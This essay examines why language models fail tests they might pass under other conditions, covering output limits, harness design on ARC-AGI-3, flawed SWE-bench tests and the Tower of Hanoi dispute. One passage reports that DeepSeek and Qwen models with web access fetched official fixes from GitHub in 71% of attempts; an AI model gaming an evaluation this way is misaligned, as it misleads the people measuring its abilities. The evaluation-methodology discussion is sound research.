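The "strawberry" question is no longer very useful as a test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the leading models of November 2025 answered it correctly but could still get slight variations wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. It also offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. The examples are a few screenshots, so they show that such errors occurred but not how common they were.

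### Too little computation before the answer

Even a model that receives the letters one by one can fail if it has to answer immediately. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process input tokens in parallel through a fixed number of layers. A *forward pass* is one run through these layers, which ends with probabilities for the next token. Each layer can use the results of earlier layers, so the number of layers limits how many calculations can depend on one another within a single pass. A longer prompt increases the amount of parallel computation but not the number of layers.

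Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and the prompt lists 200 swaps of the cups. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position before that swap. The network can combine some swaps in parallel, so it may not need 200 layers. But as far as theorists know, the depth required grows with the length of the list, while the network's depth stays the same, so the network can't find the ball in one pass if the list is long enough.

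Writing out the steps removes this limit. The model can note the ball's position after the first swap, and that note becomes part of the input to the next pass. The model then only has to work out each new position from the last note and one more swap, which a single pass can easily do.

Theoretical work by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, cited by Millière and Rathkopf, shows that transformers can't solve many sequential problems in a single forward pass, and that each extra token they write before answering widens the range of problems they can solve in principle. This result is about what a network could do with the right weights. A particular model may not have learned to track a swap correctly, so it might still fail even when it can write as many tokens as it needs. But if a model fails such a problem when it has to answer immediately, the failure is almost no evidence about whether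 it can do the individual steps.

A model can also do extra computation without writing anything. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn, that can run part of its network repeatedly before it produces a word. One test sentence is about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions, the model favoured "jars" as the thing that was too big, but after more it correctly favoured "glow sticks". Its weights and the question stayed the same, so the early mistake came from too little computation.

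If a bottleneck of this kind causes a failure, accuracy without written reasoning should fall as the number of dependent steps grows, and a larger thinking budget should raise it again. Testers need to try several budgets, though, because more thinking doesn't always help. Larni and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-27B whether strings were palindromes. Thinking raised its accuracy from 91.9% to 95.5% when the prompt had no worked examples, but lowered it from 95.2% to 88.6% when the prompt had four.

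### Answers that never arrive

A model can also fail because it runs out of space to reason before it gives an answer. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) tested three recent Qwen models and two recent DeepSeek models on 150 mathematics problems and 150 science questions. They switched off the models' separate thinking mode, but the prompts still asked for a derivation or short justification first and the final answer on the last line. A reply that hit the output limit would therefore usually contain no answer, and an ordinary scoring program would mark it wrong.

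With a limit of 2,048 tokens, 49 of the 450 Qwen replies to the mathematics problems (10.9%) ran out of tokens before giving a final answer, compared with five of the 300 DeepSeek replies. None of the 750 replies to the science questions did. Giving every model the same limit can therefore make a comparison unfair, since this limit cut off a much larger share of the Qwen models' mathematics answers.

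Yang and Hou also ran the DeepSeek models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. All five of the unfinished replies now reached an answer, and the automatic scorer marked three correct and two wrong. Five cases are very few, but they show that a model would not necessarily have answered correctly if it had been able to finish. They did not repeat the Qwen mathematics runs with the higher limit, so it is unclear how many of those 49 problems the models could have solved.

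This is the easiest mechanism to check, because the log records why each reply ended. If replies stop at the limit with no answer, the tester can raise the limit and run the test again. If the model finished and gave a wrong answer, the limit didn't cut it off.

Yang and Hou also found a likely fault in the test's scoring. The automatic scorer put the Qwen models 7.9 points ahead of the DeepSeek models in mathematics at the lower limit. Yang and Hou suspected that it had rejected some correct answers, so they had three language models judge 164 doubtful answers. When they accepted the unanimous verdicts, the DeepSeek models came out 6.9 points ahead. However, the judges had reviewed 70 DeepSeek replies and only 24 Qwen replies from the runs in this comparison, so the new ranking isn't reliable either.

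### Interference inside the network

Mechanistic interference is harder to observe, and the clearest example comes from transformers trained on a single task. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments by Neel Nanda and colleagues, who studied a transformer as it learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The transformer memorised the answers to training examples and also developed a circuit (a group of connected components) that worked out answers by a general method. Even after that circuit had formed, the memorised answers held back the network's performance on new sums until further training removed them.

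Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can contain several methods for the same task. One may be general and another only approximate, and the worse method can spoil the result of the better one.

A network whose general method is blocked by memorised answers looks much like one that has only memorised, because both do well on the training sums and badly on new ones. If interference is the cause, performance on new sums should improve when researchers suppress the memorised answers, without teaching the network anything. Suppressing them requires access to the network's internal workings, so a tester who has only the model's answers can't easily show that interference caused a failure.

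Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for something similar in general-purpose language models. A model's accuracy at giving the opposites of words can vary fourfold depending on the prompt. They examined the model's attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. When they translated the output of certain heads into the nearest words in the model's vocabulary, the words described the task. One head's output translated to "cities" for a prompt about the capital of Japan, and another's translated to "opposite" and "reverse" for a prompt about opposites.

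Yang and colleagues call these "lexical task heads". They studied 17 simple tasks, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, 73% of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it. They propose that these heads signal which task to do, while other heads retrieve the answer. If the signal is too weak, the model may retrieve something related to the question rather than the answer. When asked which company made the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the model sometimes gave the name of the film instead of Dodge.

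Prompts that led to right answers activated the lexical task heads more strongly than prompts that led to wrong ones. To test whether the heads affected the answers, the researchers took prompts the model had answered wrongly, replaced the activity of these heads with their average activity on successful prompts, and amplified it. The model then answered some of these prompts correctly. An average over many questions contains little about the answer to any particular one, so the answers must have come mostly from what the model already knew. In a related experiment, activity from a similar but different task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

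A prompt can also strengthen the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave the model a list that matched Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, followed by "Bluesmobile". They wanted the manufacturer, but the model answered "America". Ambiguous examples like the missile weakened the signal for naming the producer and strengthened the signal for naming the country. This may not count as a failure, since a person could read the list the same way.

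If weak or competing signals are the cause, wrong answers should often look like right answers to a different question. A tester can check this without examining the network's internals. Clearer or more numerous examples should also help. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose along with the number or strength of active lexical task heads as the researchers added examples. But the heads accounted for anywhere from 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task, and almost all the tasks could be described in a word or two. Nobody has shown that the same mechanism explains failures on long proofs or unfamiliar games.

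## Which gaps closed when only the test changed?

Many failures have disappeared within months, but usually because a new model replaced the old one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the same harness. Astra is clearly better at the games under those conditions, but we can't tell from its score whether Sol lacked the ability or had it and couldn't show it.

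A closed gap counts as evidence of poor elicitation here only if the model's weights were the same in both tests. The improvement must then come from the new test conditions or from luck, not from further training. Light fine-tuning is also a form of elicitation, but cases that needed it don't qualify here because it changes the weights.

This same-weights rule is hard to enforce for commercial models. Testers access a model by name, and unless the company offers a dated version, they can't be sure the name still refers to the same weights a week later. The rule is also not enough by itself, because the questions and scoring must stay the same too, and the new setup must not contain the answers.

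### Written reasoning and worked examples

In the best-known early case, from 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to questions without changing the model. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The added phrase contains no arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of the individual steps. Millière and Rathkopf take results like this as evidence that demanding an immediate answer can hide an ability.

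Later that year, Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tried written reasoning on 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. Earlier models had not beaten the average human rater on any of these tasks. With worked examples that spelled out the reasoning, Google's PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of them and OpenAI's Codex on 17. Those counts partly reflect a change of model, since some of the earlier failures were by other models. The same-weights rule requires comparing one model with and without written reasoning. Suzgun and colleagues did this too, and found that prompts without reasoning substantially understated what the models could do.

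Many current models reason before answering without being prompted to, so testers can now turn the reasoning off and see what changes. *PotARCin* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark that requires inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The model solved 37.6% of the full tasks with a thinking budget and 21.8% without one. Its accuracy also fell by 9.5 to 22.7 points on each of the five component skills. The scores without thinking come from a single run, but a drop that large and consistent is unlikely to be noise. Opus 4.6 still failed most of the full tasks with thinking, so a lack of thinking time explains only some of its failures.

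Worked examples closed a different gap, between models and people. Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested whether models could make verbs agree with distant subjects in nested sentences. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", "holds" goes with "man" and "are" with "keys". People did better than the models. But Andrew Lampinen noticed that the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, while the models got the sentences with no explanation of the task. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen, according to Millière and Rathkopf.

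A few examples seem too little to teach the models nested grammar from nothing, though they could have taught a shortcut. The same concern applies to the people, who also had training. Lampinen's result therefore removes the evidence that people were better at the task, but it doesn't prove that models and people process the sentences in the same way.

### What GPT-6 Astra could remember

In the most striking recent case, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize published both scores on 3 September 2026.

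A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the software around it, called the harness, has to store a record of the game and send it to the model before each move. The Standard harness has the two features that OpenAI blamed for GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, while the Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning and summarises old turns. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) points out that only the Standard harness's instructions invite the model to write notes for later moves. Neither harness explains the games to the model.

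ARC Prize ran both harnesses at every thinking budget, which allows a like-for-like comparison:

| Thinking budget | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |

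If Astra had to work out the game again at every move in the Standard harness, a bigger thinking budget should have helped a lot, and mostly it did. But Astra scored higher with no thinking budget than with a low one. One guess is that with no budget, it did its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps.

People disagree about what the difference between the harnesses means. If OpenAI's argument about GPT-5.6 Sol also applies to Astra, then Astra could solve the games all along and the Standard harness hindered it.

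ARC Prize thinks the harnesses measure different things. With the Standard harness, the model must decide what to keep in its notes, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. On that view, good note-taking is part of what the test measures, so the lower score isn't a mistake. TNW is more sceptical of the higher score because an "assembled system" achieved it, while OpenAI is selling a model. It acknowledges that any developer can use the same features.

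TNW's distinction is less clear than it looks, because the Standard harness is also software around a model, and somebody chose its rule for dropping old turns. ARC Prize's argument is stronger, but it is about which ability the test should measure. The 99.9% score is good evidence that Astra can work out unfamiliar games, since the weights were the same and the Provider Adapter contains no solutions. But Astra often can't do so while relying on its own notes, at least with that prompt.

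### Which part of the harness made the difference?

Lencevicius ran two experiments that help explain the gap. In the first, a model saw a fact, took some routine steps, and then had to use the fact to choose among ten options. By then the harness had dropped the fact, but in some versions the model could look it up again.

OpenAI's low-cost gpt-6-luna answered correctly in all 200 episodes where it could look the fact up, but in only 15 of 200 where it couldn't. Guessing would get about 20 right. With the full history, it was right every time in both versions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 showed the same pattern. It got all 200 correct when it could look the fact up and none when it couldn't, because it declined to choose an option rather than guess.

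A model can't use a fact it no longer has, but losing part of the record didn't reduce accuracy when the model could recover what it had lost. A harness that discards part of the record may therefore severely reduce accuracy on one benchmark without affecting it on another.

Lencevicius also added the Standard harness's invitation to take notes, but this raised gpt-6-luna's success without a lookup only to 28.5%. Its notes contained the fact in 21.5% of the episodes, and it answered correctly in all of those. So the model could use its notes but usually failed to write down what it needed. This supports ARC Prize's view that note-taking is a real weakness and worth measuring. However, results from a low-cost model are weak evidence about Astra, whose notes ARC Prize praised for their precision.

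The second experiment changed the ARC-AGI-3 harness one part at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four games:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning sent back | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (Standard) | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised (Provider Adapter) | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Using summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap without sending any private reasoning back to the model. The model wrote the summaries itself, so whatever it learned about the games came from its own play.

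These figures are rough. Lencevicius counted one run per game in each setup, and two runs of one game in the same Standard setup scored 58.2 and 18.1. The low average without notes, 36.3, would have been 49.7 if one run had not been replaced. All the runs used a model without a dated version, on different days, so we can only assume that they met the same-weights rule.

Like GPT-5.6 Sol's results, Gemini's suggest that this kind of help doesn't win the games by itself. Lencevicius reports that in ARC Prize's own runs on all 25 public games, Gemini 3.8 Flash won nine with the Provider Adapter and none with the Standard harness.

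### Harnesses that supply more than memory

Other teams have built much more elaborate harnesses for ARC-AGI-3. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games in its harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's run on the same games. The harness has a memory system and a "world-model skill", a reusable component for modelling how an environment works. GPT-5.5 scored 50.2% with both. Replacing the memory system with plain text files lowered its score to 38.4%, and keeping the memory system but using a different skill lowered it to 41.7%.

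The games and the named model are the same, so the gap seems to have closed by a very large amount. However, a component that helps a model build a world model may also supply part of the strategy. The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), treats any harness with strategies specific to these games as overfitted to them. Both a general instruction to test hypotheses and record the results and a list of rules common in the games could raise the score, but the general instruction would be less of a problem.

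Some harnesses also change as they are used. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let the software around Claude Opus 4.8 develop its own memory, skills and tools. The system scored 43.3 on the public games without this development, 59.3 when only the memory could develop, and 77.5 when the whole harness could. The model's weights stayed the same, but if the harness learns from the same games that determine its score, the improvement partly reflects practice on the test.

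Scores in these systems still depend heavily on the model. VISTA, the harness that experiment built on, reportedly scored 100 with Claude Opus 5. With memory development switched on, it scored 59.3 with Opus 4.8 and 25.9 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

One widely repeated comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model an official score of 30.16%, and NVIDIA later reported 100% with its AVO system, which adds persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the model gets stuck. But NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting and the public games, which are easier than those used for official scores. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The choice of games alone can matter, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% officially and 13.3% on the public set with the official harness.

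### A deficit that depended on the answer format

A much smaller gap reversed when researchers changed only the form of the answer. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained several open models to reason in Greek. All 12 trained versions they compared did worse than the original model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. The training seemed to have made the models lose some common sense.

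Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked the same 300 questions again but told the models to reply with only a letter. This time, the trained models came out 1.7 points ahead. The models were not trained further between the two tests, so the reversal satisfies the same-weights rule. The researchers withdrew their claim and concluded that the deficit appeared only when the models reasoned at length before answering.

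The withdrawal was right, but the reversal is weak evidence that the training did no harm. On 300 questions, a difference of 1.7 points is about five answers. When the researchers trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, its overall score on a broader test varied by 7.7 points. The agreement among 12 versions makes it less likely that the original deficit was pure chance. But if the original model happened to score unusually well, all 12 would look worse by comparison, so their results would not count as 12 independent experiments.

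Their larger test also still shows a deficit. The Greek-trained version of Qwen scored 75.8% on commonsense, compared with 82.4% for the original. It left out the required answer line in 22.9% of its replies, while the original did so in only 0.5%. Among the replies that did include the line, the scores were 78.8% and 82.8%. Format problems therefore account for part of that gap but perhaps not all of it. (The comparison is imperfect, because the two models may have left the line out on different questions.)

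But the letter-only format lowered the original model's score on logic questions to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing. Using it for every subject would have fixed one misleading result and created another.

### Tests that reject correct answers

Sometimes the test itself is flawed. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in existing software and automatic tests check the fix. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark on 23 February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

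That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Failing one of the audited tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can't program, and better prompting wouldn't fix the fault. OpenAI chose to audit tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

Models can score above 84% despite the faults. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 458 of the 492 tasks it was given. If about 82 of the 500 tasks are flawed, only 418 are not, so the model must have passed about 40 of the flawed ones. A flawed test can still accept a solution that happens to take the expected form, or one that the model remembers. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

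Faults in a test can also make a model look better than it is. In Liu and Han's early runs, the models had web access, and the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the official fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked internet access.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found a simpler fault in their own scoring program. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, but the program read "17.500" as seventeen and a half. It rejected five correct answers out of 1,100 because they followed the Greek convention.

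### Why a list of closed gaps doesn't give a rate

Cases like these show that poor elicitation happens and can be severe. They don't show how often it causes a failed test, because people are more likely to publish and remember a gap that closed than one that stayed open.

Suppose researchers try new test setups on many failures, and a share *r* of the gaps close. They publish a closure with probability *a* and an unsuccessful attempt with probability *b*. Among published attempts, the share of closures is:

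$$\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}$$

Suppose 20% of gaps close when only the test changes, and researchers publish 80% of the closures but only 10% of the failed attempts. Two thirds of the published attempts will then be closures. These numbers are invented, but published work will overstate the share of gaps that close whenever researchers are more likely to publish a closure than a failed attempt.

Selection also affects which failures people investigate. OpenAI examined the ARC-AGI-3 harness because GPT-5.6 Sol's score was surprisingly low for a model that had solved hard mathematical problems. Few companies would search as hard for a flaw in a test on which their model did surprisingly well. TNW reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing".

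Lencevicius's four games are another example, because he included only games where the two harnesses' published scores differed by at least 20 points. He acknowledges that his figures describe games where the Provider Adapter already seemed to help. The choice of game can matter a great deal. For example, the hand-built harness helped Claude Opus 4.6 in one ARC-AGI-3 environment but not in another.

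Broader comparisons show smaller effects. Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used programming harnesses and repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed a median of 13% of outcomes, as did rerunning the same setup. No harness was consistently best. On a larger set of tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points.

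There were exceptions. The OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the others with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue replies that had reached the output limit. But OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. Liu and Han also cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

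*PLE* (2026) found much the same on 85 engineering tasks, with three runs for each pairing of model and harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47.3% and 50.6% across seven harnesses. Gemini 3.8 Flash ranged from 17.8% to 28.2%, but six of its seven scores were at least 26.0%, so one poorly suited harness accounts for most of that range.

Large gaps seem to close mainly when the original setup lacked something important, such as memory, room to finish an answer or a working connection to the test. Replacing one adequate setup with another usually does much less. In *PLE*, Gemini 3.8 Flash with its best harness still scored 19 points below the worst result for Opus 5.5.

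## What did the dispute over the Tower of Hanoi results show?

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that leading reasoning models could solve small versions of the Tower of Hanoi puzzle but failed completely at larger ones. Critics blamed the test. Other researchers have since repeated it with different prompts, software and models, so we can now check most of the explanations against evidence.

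The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest disk at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *N* disks, the player moves the *N* − 1 smaller disks to the middle peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the smaller disks on top of it. If *M*(*N*) is the smallest number of moves, then:

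$$M(N)=2M(N-1)+1=2^{N}-1$$

Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the method stays the same. Three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575. A model that solves five disks but not ten may have memorised the short solution, or it may know the method and make a mistake somewhere in the long one.

### What Apple found

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, *N* red and *N* blue checkers swap sides along a row by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, a group of people must cross a river in a small boat. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of lettered blocks. The researchers chose puzzles over the usual mathematics benchmarks because they could make the puzzles harder in small steps, and because models may have seen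 the benchmark questions during training.

"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart DeepSeek-V3, and OpenAI's o3-mini. It analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, and gave Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had no tools and had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list. One illegal move made the whole answer wrong, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

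On small puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and every model failed on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. They wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size at which their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, even though most attempts were far below the token limit.

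Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. Following a method should take much less work than finding one, so a model that lacked only the method should have improved. But the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. Either they already knew the method, or they couldn't carry it out reliably, or both.

The revised paper of November 2025 reports the same result for Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle. But the algorithm supplied for that puzzle is a trial-and-error search, which tries every possible move and backs up from dead ends. A model given this algorithm still has to do most of the work of finding the solution. Only the Tower of Hanoi experiment is a fair test of whether the models could follow a method they had been given.

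### A joke that was partly right

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which originally listed Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen removed the name because the preprint server doesn't allow AI authors, but he still credits Claude with most of the writing.

According to The Decoder, Lawsen later called the paper a joke full of errors and was surprised that so many people took it seriously. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire". Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, mocked the AI enthusiasts who had relied on it. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, cared little who was right, because reasoning models were already useful to him whether or not they could solve such puzzles.

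A joke can still contain correct arguments, and Lawsen's are easy to check. He argued that the models had run out of room. The first version of his paper assumed that a model had to write out the complete list of moves at every step of its reasoning. On that assumption, 64,000 tokens would run out at six or seven disks, almost exactly where the models began to fail. But readers pointed out that the models usually wrote the list only once. At Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the list takes:

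$$10\,(2^{N}-1)\ \text{tokens}$$

The full list of moves therefore takes 2,550 tokens for eight disks, 40,950 for twelve and 81,910 for thirteen. No model could have listed the moves for 13 or more disks within Apple's limit, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes from the revised paper. The limit can't explain a failure at eight disks, because a model could have written that list 25 times within it.

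In his corrected version, Lawsen argues that the models chose to stop early. Someone who repeated the test had seen a model write that it would stop to keep its answer from getting too long. If that were the main cause of the failures, a firmer instruction might have prevented them.

But if a model stops early, the moves it has listed should still be correct. Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves early in the lists. The first mistake typically came at around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. This is strong evidence that early stopping wasn't the main problem, though it doesn't explain why the models reasoned less as the puzzles grew.

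Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" but gives no figures, and admits he could afford only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software in an exam on integration hasn't shown that she can integrate.

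Writing a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is a different task from carrying out the moves, and a model could recall the program without being able to work it out. But if the models could already state the method, it isn't surprising that supplying it in the prompt didn't help.

Lawsen also objects to how Blocks World was tested. The prompt he quotes asked for the shortest solution, although the simulator accepted any valid one, and the shortest can be far harder to find. The prompt in the revised paper doesn't ask for the shortest solution. Lawsen didn't test whether the wording had affected the results.

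### Puzzles without a solution

Lawsen's best objection was about River Crossing. In this puzzle, *N* actors and their *N* agents use one boat to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues gave the boat two seats for two or three pairs and three seats for any larger number. With three seats, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, so they had marked models wrong on puzzles that could not be solved.

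Shojaee and colleagues left those sizes out of the revised paper, but gave a shift in "puzzle dynamics" as the reason, not a lack of solutions. They also replied that most models had already failed at the three-pair puzzle, which can be solved in 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong at about the fourth crossing, yet it almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. They suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training.

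Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases and ten attempts at each. Gemini had little trouble when the boat had two or four seats, and it reliably solved a four-seat puzzle with 100 pairs. It did much worse with three seats and four or five pairs, and five pairs was the hardest case.

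The puzzle with 100 pairs takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. The boat has four seats, so two pairs can cross together and one can return to fetch the next, and every actor stays with their agent. A three-seat boat can't hold two whole pairs, so the solver has to split pairs up and check the rule for everyone on both banks. Gemini could write a very long correct answer when each move was simple, so length is unlikely to explain its failures at four and five pairs.

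Gemini's results don't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have solved the puzzle with three pairs, because the two models have different weights.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and it never recovers from one. Its chance of completing a puzzle of *n* moves is then:

$$P(\text{success})=p^{n}$$

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) | 15 disks (32,767 moves) |
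|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% | Almost 0 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% | Almost 0 |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% | 4% |

A model that gets 99.9% of single moves right would be excellent by the standards of most tests, but it would almost never solve the puzzle with 15 disks. Because each added disk doubles the number of moves, a constant error rate per move makes success appear to collapse suddenly when researchers plot it against the number of disks.

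DeepSeek-R1's results roughly fit this pattern. It solved 18.2% of its attempts at eight disks, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate, it should solve nine disks about 3% of the time, or less than once in 25 attempts. Shojaee and colleagues report that its accuracy collapsed at nine disks, but this could have happened without R1 getting any worse at individual moves.

Lawsen gives a similar formula for tokens but rejects the argument because it assumes that a model can't recognise its limits and adapt to them. His objection is reasonable when a model is allowed to write a program instead of listing every move. It is weaker when the model must list them all, although even then the model could check its work.

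The formula doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks. If its accuracy per move had been constant, the first mistake should have come at about the same point in both puzzles. It seems to have become less accurate with more disks.

Some critics blamed the randomness in how models write. A model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so over a long answer it will sometimes pick a bad one. To test this, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at *temperature zero*, which always picks the most probable token. It then failed at eight disks instead of nine. On Blocks World it failed at four blocks. With random picks, it had solved 44.1% of its attempts at that size and didn't collapse until 30 blocks.

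These runs show that removing the sampling randomness doesn't fix the problem. They are weak evidence for anything more, because a model at temperature zero gives nearly the same answer every time, so the runs at each puzzle size amount to about one attempt. They also don't rule out compounding error. A model can be wrong on one move in 150 because it misjudges certain positions, and it will misjudge them at any temperature.

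### Asking for a few moves at a time

If the length of the answer were the problem, splitting the puzzle into short requests should help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles of three to ten disks. They gave it the current position, asked for the next few moves, then repeated this from the resulting position. Gemini still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks.

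Gemini also wrote less per request once the puzzles became too hard. Each request asked for only a few moves, so this counts against Lawsen's idea that models cut their answers short to avoid writing out a long list.

The researchers also had two copies of Gemini take turns, each proposing the next few moves. This worked worse, and problems began at four disks. The copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

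Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the models have intrinsic weaknesses as well as output limits. Their experiment makes output length an unlikely explanation, at least for Gemini. But splitting 255 moves among many requests still leaves 255 chances to go wrong, so compounding error could explain the result.

Short requests may also have made the puzzle harder in one respect. A model that sees only a position halfway through has to work out where it is in the solution, while one that writes the whole solution can continue a pattern it has started.

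### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) reported a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode.

Their system, called MAKER, requests each move separately. It asks for the same move several times and accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes. It also discards any reply longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since the researchers had noticed that confused replies tended to be long.

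The prompts gave the model a great deal of help:

- the rules of the puzzle, with a solved example for three disks;
- the previous move and the current position of every disk;
- a procedure for choosing the next move: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and otherwise make the only legal move that doesn't involve it.

For each request, the model only had to apply this procedure once and write down the new position, which the software passed to the next request. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy to separate carrying out a plan from coming up with one. They add that models often suggested the same strategy when the prompt left it out, so they could probably have come up with it themselves. But the million correct moves aren't evidence of planning, because the model was given the strategy.

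Voting is what made such a long run possible. If a single reply is right with probability *p* and all wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that the right answer is first to lead by *k* votes is:

$$\frac{p^{k}}{p^{k}+(1-p)^{k}}$$

Meyerson and colleagues found an error rate of roughly one in 1,000 for replies of normal length. If the rate were exactly one in 1,000, the system would have practically no chance of solving 20 disks without voting. If it required a lead of two votes, it would choose a wrong move about once in a million and have a 35% chance of solving the puzzle. With a lead of three, it would choose a wrong move about once in a billion and succeed 99.9% of the time.

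This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and they mostly were. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one step of the full run needed 18 votes, because in some replies the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

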